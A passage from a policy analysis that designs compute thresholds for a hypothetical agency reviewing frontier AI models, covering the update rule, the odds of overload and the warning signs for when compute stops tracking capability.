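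The table also shows that a rule's coverage depends on whether it requires both revenue and spending or only one of them. The laboratory with no product spends $3 billion a year and has trained one of the largest models in the world. It falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers because that bill requires both revenue and spending, but Anthropic's framework covers it because spending alone is enough. For safety, this choice in a federal law may matter more than the choice between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.

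### A design for an agency that can review 15 models a year

Suppose a new agency has staff for 15 full reviews in 2027 and its task is to find dangerous new abilities before release. It needs a threshold that stays close to the largest runs. The agency counts a training run and all later versions of the resulting model as one case, so that frequent product releases do not use up its capacity. Developers report their compute confidentially, and the largest finished run used 10^27 FLOP.

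A threshold of 10^26, a tenth of the largest run, would give the agency too many cases. Forecasts put 8 to 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, which matches the agency's capacity, but the threshold will stay fixed for twelve months while the largest runs keep growing. At 5x a year, a threshold that starts one order of magnitude below the largest run ends the year 1.7 orders below it, for an average of 1.35. With 12 models per order of magnitude, the agency should expect about 16 cases.

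Starting at a fifth of the largest run solves this. The gap begins at 0.7 orders of magnitude and ends at 1.4, so it averages about one. The threshold for 2027 is therefore 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If models arrive independently of one another, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of an overload:

| Models a year per order of magnitude | Expected cases | Chance of more than 15 |
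|---|---|---|
| 8, from Epoch AI's median scenario | 8 | 1% |
| 12, between the two forecasts | 12 | 16% |
| 15, from Kumar and Manning | 15 | 43% |

The agency plans for 12 models and keeps the other three places for smaller models that it selects. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million at 2024 prices, so the agency doesn't need a company-size test to protect small firms.

It adds a second, lower threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to find the models worth calling in for review. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds only has to file a short form with the model's training compute and the results of a few standard tests. The form is a light burden even for a startup, and the agency also learns from the filings how many models are just below the review threshold.

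The update rule is simple enough to put in the law. Every January, the agency sets the review threshold at a fifth of the largest run reported, but never raises it more than fivefold in one year. The reporting threshold stays at a tenth of the review threshold. Based on public estimates, the rule would have set the review threshold at 10^25 FLOP for both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, a fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26 FLOP, but the limit on increases would have held the threshold at 5 × 10^25. That would have kept models the size of GPT-5 under review, though the agency would have had more models to review that year. Without the limit, one company's unusually large run would have exempted most of its competitors from review.

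Before each increase, the agency uses some of its spare review slots to test models that the new threshold would exempt. If one of them has a dangerous ability, the agency keeps reviewing models at that level of compute, even if the formula would exempt them.

The agency also needs to know when compute has stopped working as a filter. Each December, it lists the ten new models with the highest scores on its tests for dangerous abilities and counts how many were below the review threshold, treating three or more as a warning sign. If only a tenth of top models are normally below the threshold, chance alone would produce three or more in about 7% of years. If the true share has risen to 40%, the count will reach three in 83% of years. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have set off the warning in 2025, because most leading models that year appear to have used less compute than that.

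If more than 15 cases arrive two years running while the top ten are nearly all above the threshold, the agency can raise the threshold by half, which removes about two cases a year. If the warning sign of missed models appears, changing the threshold will not help much, because compute no longer tracks capability closely. The agency should then freeze the threshold and give its 15 places to the models with the most worrying test results, using compute only to decide who has to file the form.
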